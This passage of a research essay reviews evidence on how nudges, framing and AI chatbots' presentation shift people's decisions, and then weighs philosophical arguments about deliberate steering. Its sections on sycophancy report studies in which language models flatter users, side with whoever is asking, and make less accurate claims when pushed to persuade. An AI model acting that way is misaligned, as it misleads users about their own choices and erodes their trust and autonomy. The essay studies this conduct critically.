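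On average, a nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what the government wanted from 17.2% to 18.6%, a gain of 1.4 points. The academic trials reported a gain of 8.7 points. By the conversion above, the nudge units' result is a d of about 0.05, almost the same as the RoBMA estimate from the academic literature. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is good evidence that the average effect of ordinary nudges is small, though above zero.

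The academic average of 8.7 points was inflated in more than one way. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, traced the three largest effects behind it to a Swedish supermarket where someone dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others supposedly tripled their share of sales, from 25% to 76%. But the comparison was with the previous week's sales, not with a randomly assigned group. Without the supermarket paper, the average falls to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos accepted the lower figure after their own checks, and noted that it was still far above 1.4.

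They attribute about 70% of the original gap to publication bias made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, the academic trials more often involved talking to people in person. They also found that more than four times as many academic papers had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it. That is hard to explain without selection for significance. Schimmack's analysis of a different set of studies could neither confirm nor rule out such selection.

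The nudge units' results also have limits. They come from government messages about things like savings plans and building repairs, and the comparison leaves out defaults, which the units hardly ever tested. Reading a letter about a savings plan is quite different from a half-hour conversation with an AI that repeatedly asks about one's father.

More recent corrections also give low averages, and they confirm that the results depend heavily on the method. Hardaker and colleagues applied RoBMA to 144 estimates of attempts to change environmental behaviour, and the average fell from 0.09 to zero, with a Bayes factor of 63.5 against an effect. The spread of true effects was also small, at 0.04. When they used only selection models, without PET and PEESE, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. The 11 estimates labelled as nudges in the dataset still averaged 0.17 after the full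 correction, though zero remained possible. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a broader analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudging with about 30 million participants. Its corrected average was indistinguishable from zero, but most of those meta-analyses were of low quality, which pooling can't fix.

### Framing

The evidence on the Asian disease problem is much stronger. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) covers the research on choices between a certain option and a gamble. Kühberger and Steiger's 2018 meta-analysis estimated the effect at d = 0.52 after correcting for publication bias, higher than the uncorrected estimate of 0.31 from a smaller set of studies 20 years earlier.

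Replications support this estimate without needing any correction. Laboratories in the Many Labs project ran the same experiment and pooled every result, including any failures, and found d = 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic found 0.61, and *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports 0.69. The two pandemic samples probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

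The framing effect is smaller in later samples than in the original experiment. In *Online panels in social science research*, 74% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, and 41% when it was about deaths. On another panel the shares were 64% and 37%. The gaps were therefore 33 and 27 points, compared with 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's students. So at least a quarter to a third of people would choose differently on this problem depending on the wording, rather than at least half.

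The effect also doesn't depend on the details of the story. Kühberger describes a study by DeKay and colleagues that systematically varied the problem, replacing human lives with money, animals or crops and changing the size of the stakes and the probabilities. The average gap was still about 26 points. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found framing effects even when the descriptions left nothing out. This finding addresses the suspicion that readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", because it leaves the other 400 unmentioned. In that case, the two wordings wouldn't state the same facts.

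Other gain and loss wordings have much smaller effects. Goal framing presents the same action through either the benefits of taking it or the disadvantages of not taking it, as in a leaflet urging cancer screening. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses of such messages found very small and mostly insignificant effects, around d = 0.10 in some of them. For attribute framing, such as "80% lean" and "20% fat", he knew of only one meta-analysis, which was about food. It found that the positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) but almost none on intentions (d = 0.05).

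In a reflection aid, likewise, a frame could strongly affect how the woman with the ailing father talks about leaving her job but have little effect on whether she leaves. A designer who measures only her attitude after the chat may therefore overestimate the tool's influence on her decision. The Asian disease figures could also overstate that influence, because she isn't choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble with stated odds. But emphasis frames might have larger effects than the equivalence frames in these studies, because they can remind her of something she had forgotten, and none of these figures rules that out.

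### Defaults

The main source on defaults, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68. When people simply accepted or refused an option, making it the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points. These figures compare two opposite defaults, so the difference between either default and a question with no default may well be smaller.

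Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their result. One test, which fills gaps in the pattern of published results, added eight missing studies, all with larger effects, and the average rose to 0.80. But the researchers warn that another of their checks is unreliable when effects vary as widely as these do. After Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias, their estimate for structural nudges ranged from 0 to 0.43. That also leaves room for doubt, although structural nudges include much besides defaults. The default effect is probably large on average, but no study as decisive as Many Labs has confirmed its size.

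Of the 58 comparisons behind the average, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to take the option. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, notes that effects ranged from about −0.5 to 2, and cites policy studies in which organ donation defaults failed to increase donation. Simonsohn and colleagues describe a milder case, in which economists registering for a conference could pay to offset the carbon from their flights. When they had to opt in, 39% paid, compared with 44% when they had to opt out.

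Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Both could easily apply to a reflection aid. If an AI says, "Unless you'd rather not, let's plan how you'll tell your manager," the woman may well take it as advice to resign. But staying in her job is already the status quo, whatever the AI writes.

Even a strong default may have less effect in the long run than it first seems to. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that began to enrol new employees in a retirement plan automatically, raise their contributions automatically over time, or both. Employees could always opt out. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. When they estimated the effect roughly as early studies had, using the first year of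 employment and assuming that 85% of people accepted the automatic increases, saving rose by 2.6% of income. When they tracked the savings for longer, the increase was 0.6% of income.

Part of the difference arose because employees without the default caught up by raising their contributions themselves, and many of those with it opted out. Across a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. The rest of the difference arose because many employees changed jobs before they were entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and people leaving a firm withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. These losses have little to do with how long a default influences people. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms are a small sample, but they cite larger datasets with similar withdrawal rates.

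A survey taken right after a conversation with a reflection aid could exaggerate the aid's influence for the same reason. People who would have reached the same decision a month later anyway will look as if the aid had persuaded them. But this depends on whether they can still reverse the decision. If a frame led the woman to stay in her job, she can resign next month, but if it led her to resign, she may not get the job back.

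### What the sizes mean for the inevitability argument

Small average effects weaken the case for steering. Suppose a designer chooses the opening about salary and pension because she believes most people regret giving up a secure job. If the opening works like an average nudge, and half of users would have stayed anyway, about 16 more in every 1,000 will stay. Even if she is right about most people, the benefit is small, because few users change their decision and some of those who do would have been right to leave.

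Small effects also weaken the complaint against steering, since an opening that changes one decision in 60 takes little control away from users as a group. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this doesn't cancel out the loss of benefits. When a nudge works less well, its benefits shrink in proportion, but many of the objections to it do not. If it is wrong for a doctor to describe an operation misleadingly, it is still wrong when the description doesn't influence the patient, and a hidden nudge is just as hidden if it fails. Dung allows that other objections, such as that nudges undermine people's agency, may shrink along with the effect, at least on some readings.

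Dung also argues that weak nudges are a poor use of public money. This applies less to an AI system, because rewording its first question costs almost nothing. But finding out which wording is better costs money, and a designer who hasn't found out may be steering people the wrong way.

Even so, a designer can't assume that a particular frame is harmless. If true effects have an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as in RoBMA, about 30% of nudges have an effect above 0.2 in the intended direction and about 21% have one that large in the opposite direction. Starting from an even split, roughly half of nudges would therefore move at least 8 people in every 100 in one direction or the other. These proportions depend on true effects following a bell curve, which Schimmack questions. If he is right, fewer nudges backfire and more do nothing, but a few have large effects. In either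 case, a designer can learn very little from the average about the effect of her own opening.

She probably can't judge it by intuition either. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials, and the median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. People who worked on nudges professionally did much better, with a median of 1.95 points, but they were predicting an average, not identifying which nudges worked. It is also hard to tell which users a frame will affect. Kühberger found no consistent link between people's thinking styles and how strongly risky-choice framing influences them, and even skill with numbers made little difference.

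She can test it, however, by randomly assigning users to two openings and comparing what they decide. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 on an evenly balanced decision, she would need about 1,250 users. For an effect of 0.04, she would need about 31,000. A company with millions of users could run either test, but a small clinic with its own reflection aid might manage only the first.

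## How much does an AI's framing move its users?

Experiments on AI systems have produced results as varied as those in the research on nudges. One chatbot raised the share of people choosing an option by 37 percentage points just by calling it the current arrangement. Another discussed a charitable donation with people but didn't clearly change what they gave. In many of the larger trials, the AI also supplied facts and arguments, so the results don't measure framing alone.

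### Experiments that come close to isolating the frame

The 37-point effect comes from *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026). A chatbot gave people decision problems from earlier questionnaire studies and, for some participants, described one option as the status quo. In a problem about dividing a safety budget between cars and highways, this raised the share choosing a 60–40 split from 14% to 51%. In a choice between jobs at two colleges, the share choosing the college labelled the status quo rose from 53% to 70%, a smaller effect than in the original questionnaire study. In an investment problem, the label made no detectable difference.

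The label is closer to a default than to an equivalence frame because it adds information about how things stand now. But the chatbot gave no argument for the option, so the effect was not ordinary persuasion. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the same device ranged from very effective to ineffective across three problems.

AI summaries frame an issue through what they emphasize. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages about debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The table gives the difference from the pages without a summary, as Cohen's d.

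| What people reported | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| What they intended to do | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Readers of the two summaries therefore differed by about 0.5 standard deviations in attitude, but only about 0.3 in what they intended to do. Research on food labels shows a similar gap between attitudes and intentions. Because the summaries contained different information, these figures combine the effect of emphasis with the effect of learning something new.

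Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of order more cleanly by putting the same summary either at the top or in the middle of the page. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, by 0.10 for the benefit summary and 0.17 for the harm summary, though only the harm result was significant on its own. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support.

Xu and colleagues made their summaries one-sided on purpose, but ordinary summaries can also change the framing of their source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of news interviews and product reviews with the originals. Most of the models, which are now old, changed the framing in about 15% of cases, for instance by turning a neutral interview into a negative one. Phi-3-mini, a small model, did so in 34.5%. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that AI summaries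 of news articles can introduce a frame that a human summary of the same article lacks, even in science and public health. Both papers measured the texts and not their effect on readers, and slight changes in framing probably move people less than the one-sided summaries in the search experiment did.

### When the AI also argues

The largest persuasion trials are a poor guide to framing, but they give an idea of how far a conversation can move someone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the models to argue for one side, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people 11.8 points further than a control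 group that had no such conversation. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomized the strategy the model was told to use. A model told just to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did significantly worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. It is the strategy most like an emphasis frame, so in political argument, changing the emphasis seems to add less than providing more information. But the information did not have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

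In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the facts constant and vary only the values. They assigned 336 Americans to a chatbot that favoured cutting defence spending, one that favoured raising it, or a neutral one, and measured people's preferences on an eight-point scale. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the pro-spending chatbot moved preferences up by 0.43 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The pro-cuts chatbot moved them down by 0.19 points, which could easily be chance.

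The experiment by Wise and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of framing, although they attribute the shift to framing alone. They instructed both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince the user", so the chatbots could also choose which facts to press and how hard. Their evidence that the wrong frame can backfire is very weak. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot in favour of cuts, 12 wanted more spending afterwards, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral chatbot.

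### Writing with a slanted assistant

A reflection aid may offer to finish the user's sentences or draft her list of reasons. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues as the first to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed it up with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about topics such as the death penalty while an autocomplete tool suggested text that leaned one way. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants' attitudes moved about half a point toward the tool's position on a 1-to-5 scale, even when they did not accept the suggestions.

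Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. This counts against Gelfand's proposal that doctors warn patients about nudges, although a warning that a tool is biased is less specific than telling a patient that scrubs make people favour surgery.

Interviews and observation in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest how the influence might work. The writers freely accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, and the finished text still leaned toward the assistant's views. If an AI suggested three reasons for the woman to leave her job and none for her to stay, she could sincerely agree with all three. The paper does not establish cause and effect, and autocomplete suggestions contain small arguments as well as emphasis,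 so this research doesn't isolate the effect of framing either.

### Advice on personal and moral decisions

People say they act on what an AI tells them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice. In a control group who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, a difference of only 16 percentage points. This difference is hard to interpret because advice about a hobby differs from advice about a marriage, and some people would have done what the AI suggested anyway. People followed specific, actionable advice about as often as general advice. The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the chat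 about hobbies.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions rather than their reports, by asking them how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest got no advice. In the final sample of 572, which included the human advisers, people donated £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant.

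The AI may still have had an effect. The AI group donated £4.60 less than the group without advice, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the data are compatible with anything from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase. The experiment shows that people's opinion of an adviser is a poor measure of its influence. Participants rated the AI almost a standard deviation more convincing than the human advisers, yet donations were about the same after both kinds of advice.

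Neither experiment varied the frame of the advice, and neither did the career-reflection trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed. In that trial, half the participants discussed a set of questions with an agent, and half answered nearly the same questions in writing on a form. In the larger of its two studies, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful, with standardized differences of 0.04 to 0.08. A month later they were also exploring a wider range of careers. Participants using the form had to state each decision only once and could give any answer, while the agent kept asking. So the conversation seems to have had a small influence beyond that of the questions.

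### Accepting the user's framing

A designer who worries about imposing a frame might let the AI adopt the user's. Language models already tend to do this. It is part of a broader behavior that Myra Cheng and colleagues call social sycophancy, in which a model protects the image users want to have of themselves, for example by approving of what they did or accepting the assumptions in their question. *When the market asks no price* summarizes the results of their benchmark, ELEPHANT. On moral questions, models protected the user's self-image up to 46 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases.

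Suppose the woman writes that her brother is leaving their father's care entirely to her, and her brother writes that she cares more about her salary than about their father. A model with this habit could easily tell both of them they are right. Both would then go into their next conversation more sure of themselves.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports a live study in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. People also trusted the sycophantic answers more and, according to The Transmitter, often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

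The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the flattering version and how much from the critical one because, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, it doesn't show what would have happened without any AI. They therefore included a group with no chat in their own experiment. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then those outside the no-chat group talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

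The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument if the argument supported the user's existing leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who had started with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected such a chatbot to push people further apart. The most likely explanation for the narrowing is that people came across something they hadn't considered, even in a lopsided conversation. On questions with a correct answer, they also became slightly more accurate.

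Results from the more sycophantic chatbot show that the selection of arguments still mattered. That chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if the user would welcome it, and it did not narrow the gap, which was about as wide as it was without any chat. Comparing the two chatbots gives the best evidence here on how emphasis affects actual choices, since both used AI and both gave reasons. But the more sycophantic chatbot was also more flattering, so the difference may not be due to emphasis alone.

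Agreement may not be the most harmful thing an agent does. In the career trial, the agent praised some users in 24% of its turns and others in 73%, and Nepal and colleagues found no link between the amount of praise and any outcome. But they did not measure whether the agent had accepted a bad premise. Users may also find it hard to object to agreement. In the donation experiment, people who thought their adviser more sycophantic also thought it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which draws on 877 people's ratings of chatbot conversations, similarly found that sycophancy and empathy tend to go together.

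### How a conversation differs from a cafeteria

The designer of a conversational aid can't check in advance what every user will see, as a cafeteria director can, because the model writes each turn anew. Nepal and colleagues found that the same instructions produced at least one challenge to the user's thinking in 45% of cases and none in the rest. The instructions also gave the designers limited control. The agent challenged people in about 1% of its turns in both the larger and the smaller study, although only the larger study's instructions asked for gentle challenges. Newer models may follow such instructions better. None of these experiments compared a fixed frame with one that the model rewrites each time, so they don't show whether the variation makes the influence stronger or just harder to predict.

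A conversation also adapts to the person, which a printed form cannot do. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97, and it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated its users. A designer who tested only the model's direct answer would have expected very different advice from what people got.

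Tailoring answers to a profile of the user seems to matter less. Giving the model personal information added 0.43 points to its persuasiveness in the political trials, and raised the share of people who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% in the British advice study. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Those whose model was told to personalize its answers were at first less inclined to take its advice than those with an ordinary model (d of about −0.4). However, these studies measured persuasion and compliance, and didn't test whether a model can find the frame that would move a particular person.

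There is some evidence that a conversation gains influence over many turns. In the political trials, people moved about 7 points after reading a 200-word message from an AI and about 10 after a conversation with it. But a conversation can contain more facts than a short message, which could explain the extra 3 points. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's willingness to take the model's advice rose by 0.08 standard deviations with each daily session, whether or not the model was personalized. Everyone in that study talked to an AI, so some of the increase may reflect growing familiarity with the task.

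*Who Accommodates Whom?* cites an experiment that is especially relevant to a tool for thinking about oneself. Users' descriptions of their own personality shifted toward the traits the AI displayed, and more so in longer conversations. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes work by Glickman and Sharot in which repeated exchanges with an AI amplified people's biases in perceptual, emotional and social judgements. But none of the experiments above kept one frame constant and varied how often a person encountered it, so we don't know whether ten mild reminders of the pension would move the woman ten times as far as one, or start to annoy her.

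Finally, a few models serve very many people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. If thousands of cafeteria directors each choose the order of the food, their mistakes may partly cancel out, but a slant in one model recurs in all its conversations. Switching to a competitor may not help much. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, those models were, on average, about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment.

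A chatbot that draws many people's choices together is useful when there is a correct answer. But a question like whether to leave a job to care for a parent may have no answer that is right for everyone, and the same advice could make people's lives more alike than their values are. Writing already shows some convergence. *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites estimates that up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts showed signs of AI editing by early 2024, and studies in which AI help made different people's writing more similar. No comparable evidence exists yet for personal decisions.

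Outsiders would find it hard to collect evidence of how much an AI's framing moves its users. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people outside the major providers have little insight into how companies configure their models, how often they change the settings, or what the combined effects are.

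## Does unavoidable influence permit deliberate steering?

An AI's framing influences its users, sometimes slightly and sometimes a great deal, and no designer can reduce that influence to zero. The inevitability argument moves from this fact to a permission. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Every presentation of a decision influences what people choose.
2. If an influence is unavoidable, nobody can object to it as such.
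3. Among unavoidable influences, a designer should choose the one that is best for the chooser.
4. Designers may therefore steer people toward their own good.

The first premise, that influence is unavoidable, is true, but only trivially. The rest of the argument is moral, and experiments on framing can't establish it. Some defenders of nudging go further than saying it is permitted. *The Ethics of Nudging* (Sunstein, 2015) says that if welfare is the guide, ethics requires a good deal of nudging. *Should We Nudge Informed Consent?* (Brooks, 2013) argues that because nudges are unavoidable, doctors should ask only how best to nudge.

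### Is unavoidable influence beyond objection?

In *For Your Own Good*, the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg (2016) defends this step with the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they can do. Nobody can arrange a cafeteria or explain an option without influencing someone, she points out, so nobody can have a duty to avoid such influence.

One of her examples comes from the legal scholar William Simon, who early in his career defended a housekeeper he calls Mrs. Jones against a charge of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Mrs. Jones, who was black, said that the other driver, who was white, had caused the accident and driven off. She could go to trial or accept a plea deal, which would leave her with a criminal record that she could apply to have sealed after a year. Simon refused to decide for her. He explained the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and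 ended by saying that it probably wouldn't do her any practical harm, "but it wouldn't be total justice". Mrs. Jones was ready to refuse the deal, but she took it after a more experienced lawyer went over the same considerations with her. He left the disadvantages of a trial until last, described the remote possibility of jail in slightly more detail and didn't mention total justice.

Simon was trying to leave the decision to his client, as a reflection aid is supposed to, but he influenced her anyway. He had to present the considerations in some order, so it would be unfair to blame him simply for influencing her. But suppose the second lawyer left the trial until last because he wanted her to take the deal. He could have explained the options without that purpose, even if he had ended up using the same words. The principle that duties require ability excuses him for influencing her, but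 not for trying to change her mind through the order of his explanation.

Influence that nobody intends may still be objectionable if someone could reduce it. Chwang, in *Consent’s Been Framed* (2015), compares framing with ignorance. Doctors can't remove all of a patient's ignorance, but they still have to explain the most important facts. By the same reasoning, a designer who can't remove every framing effect should still deal with the serious ones.

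### Deliberate and accidental influence

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think the intention behind an influence matters morally. In a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they accept that people often choose just as badly without being nudged. But they argue that deliberately shaping people's choices still "imposes the will of one agent on another" and reduces people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own evaluations and deliberation.

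Hausman and Welch ask readers to imagine that subliminal messages worked, and that the government made television stations flash "Brush your teeth!" during popular programmes. A driver who wears a seat belt only because the law requires it has still decided to obey the law, whereas someone who brushes his teeth because of a hidden message has made no such decision. They conclude that the message could threaten liberty more than the law does, even though only the law punishes people.

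They also write that when shaping is unavoidable, it must be permissible, which sounds like the inference they criticize. Their position is consistent if they mean that a choice must take some form, but nobody has to design that form to produce a particular result. They add that even if every attempt at rational persuasion also worked partly through a soft smile or an air of authority, persuading someone with facts would still have a very different aim from exploiting their inattention.

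One of Lichtenberg's three replies is that "imposing" is the wrong word, because it suggests that people can't escape. This is fair for most nudges, since the average one probably changes the decisions of only one or two people in 100. But those one or two may have no idea that they were influenced.

She also argues that imposing one's will can be bad and still be justified, since everyone except anarchists accepts laws that do this. That is true, but it changes the argument, because the justification now depends on whether the benefits of steering outweigh the harm to autonomy. Someone has to show that they do, and the fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't show it.

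Her remaining reply is that some nudges aren't bad. In one three-month experiment, the US government moved the signature box from the end of a form to the beginning, and companies using the new form reported owing an extra $1.59 million in rebates. A form needs a signature box somewhere, and it is hard to see what is wrong with putting it where people answer more honestly. But the companies already had a duty to report what they owed, while a woman deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father has no comparable duty that would settle the question.

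Lichtenberg adds that if public bodies refuse to nudge, they leave nudging to companies such as PepsiCo, which act in their own interests. The woman's employer may also be trying to keep her, and her brother may want her to resign. A reflection aid could help her notice both pressures. But to offset them by steering her, its designer would have to know what they are and how strong they are. Two users with the same question could be under opposite pressures.

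### The crowded subway

Robert Noggle objects to deliberate influence with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. As the doors close, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job onto the platform to make him late. The shove isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Noggle concludes that unavoidable influence doesn't "by itself" make it legitimate to influence people on purpose in non-rational ways, which leaves open the possibility that something else might.

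The philosopher Samuel Director replies in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that the shove is wrong because it harms the rival. If Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it in a way that is harmless or even helpful. So the case shows only that people shouldn't steer others toward harm.

Director's positive argument concerns a doctor who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. If either description manipulates the patient, and manipulation is always wrong to some degree, then the doctor commits the same kind of wrong whichever she uses. A fault that two options share equally can't be a reason to prefer one of them, so the doctor should decide on other grounds, and the obvious one is the patient's good. Director claims that inevitability makes the wrongness irrelevant to the choice, not that it stops the framing from being manipulative.

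The reply about harm seems too quick. Suppose Jones pushes a stranger off the train one stop early because he thinks a walk would do her good, and he is right. He hasn't harmed her, but she could reasonably tell him that where she gets off is none of his business. So steering someone toward her own good can also be objectionable, at least when it is as forceful as a shove. Framing is usually much easier to resist, so a complaint about it would be weaker.

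Noggle's story is also an imperfect parallel, because nobody had to end up on the platform, whereas a patient has to hear one of the figures first. In a closer parallel, the crowd is about to force one of two passengers out, and Jones has to lean toward one or the other. If he leans toward his rival to get the job, he still seems to wrong the rival, although someone was going to be pushed out anyway. If he leans toward a passenger who wanted to get off at that station, nobody has much of a complaint. The reason for his choice matters even when he can't avoid choosing. But Director is also right that choosing for someone's benefit can be fine, provided that Jones knows where the passenger wants to go.

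### Is the fault really equal?

Director's principle about shared faults is sound, but it applies only when the options share the fault equally, and different framings of a decision often don't.

Framings can differ in how strongly they influence users. One opening may shift the decisions of 8 users in 100, and another may have almost no effect. If a framing is objectionable because its influence is non-rational, the weaker opening is less objectionable, and a designer who has tested both can choose it.

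Frames can also differ in what they leave out. Director discusses equivalence frames, which withhold nothing from the patient, but a reflection aid mostly uses emphasis frames. An opening that mentions both the woman's pension and her afternoons with her father still has to put one first, but it leaves out less than an opening that mentions only one.

Finally, designers can differ in their purpose. Of the two who adopted the same opening about costs, one chose it for its clarity and the other to keep people in their jobs. Both are at fault if the fault lies in influencing the user. But Hausman and Welch believe it lies in trying to substitute one's own judgment for the user's, and on their view only the designer who was steering is at fault. Her fault doesn't cancel out, because she could have avoided steering.

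Defenders of steering can answer that once a designer can predict each opening's effect, she has to choose between outcomes. That is a different argument, since it depends on what she knows and not just on every presentation having an influence.

### The dispute over medical consent

Director's argument is part of a dispute over whether a patient's consent is valid, and so makes treatment permissible, if a different wording would have led her to refuse. Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, thinks that framing leads to a paradox. Suppose a patient agrees to surgery when told that 90% of patients survive, but would refuse if told that 10% die. Both descriptions are true and relevant. She seems to have waived her right not to be operated on by agreeing under one description, but also to have kept it because she would refuse under the other. Shlomo Cohen, in *Nudging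 and Informed Consent* (2013), is much less worried about influencing patients and defends nudging them in a wide range of conditions, but concedes that nudging can improperly exploit their cognitive weaknesses.

The four positions compare as follows. Part of the summary of Hanna's view comes from Director.

| | Does framing undermine consent? | What should the doctor do? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Not necessarily | Nudge the patient toward the better treatment, when this isn't improper exploitation |
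| Hanna | Yes | Give consent less weight and frame toward the medically better option |
| Chwang | Yes, in medicine | Reduce the framing effect and then ask for consent |
| Director | No | Frame toward the option that best achieves what the patient wants |

Cohen, Hanna and Director all allow doctors to steer, although they disagree about how framing affects consent. Chwang does not allow steering.

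One of Cohen's arguments is that informed consent is meant to prevent coercion and deception, and that choosing between two true and equivalent figures involves neither. Chwang rejects this argument, replying that someone who takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood to have sex with her hasn't coerced or deceived her, but her consent is clearly invalid. The example shows that Cohen's argument is incomplete, because consent can fail in other ways, though being drunk impairs judgment far more than hearing a survival rate does.

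Director defends consent by pointing out how often it depends on trivial things. People agree to sleep with someone partly because of the person's cologne, and accept invitations because they happen to be in a good mood. If a customer orders the salad special but would have ordered the steak had the waiter mentioned that instead, it would be absurd for him to refuse to bring the salad. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, similarly argues that a tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently doesn't by itself invalidate consent.

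The waiter example is convincing, but it is about how to treat a decision once someone has made it. If the woman resigns after reading the opening about her father, her employer should accept her letter, however much the opening influenced her. It doesn't follow that the designer was entitled to write the opening in order to make her resign. Director separates these questions. If an evil doctor used framing to get a patient to agree to a treatment that was bad for her, Director would still count her consent as valid and condemn the doctor for other reasons. So even if framing never undermines consent, deliberate steering could still be wrong.

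Director and Chwang also disagree about whether anyone can remove framing effects. Director doubts it, citing the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who found little evidence that teaching people about biases rids them of those biases. Chwang cites a study in which framing effects on medical decisions disappeared when people filled out a short questionnaire about the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that had mattered most to them. Filling out such a questionnaire is much like using a reflection aid. A single study is weak evidence, but if the result holds for other decisions, an aid could reduce some of the influence that proponents of the inevitability argument treat as given.

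### Best for whom?

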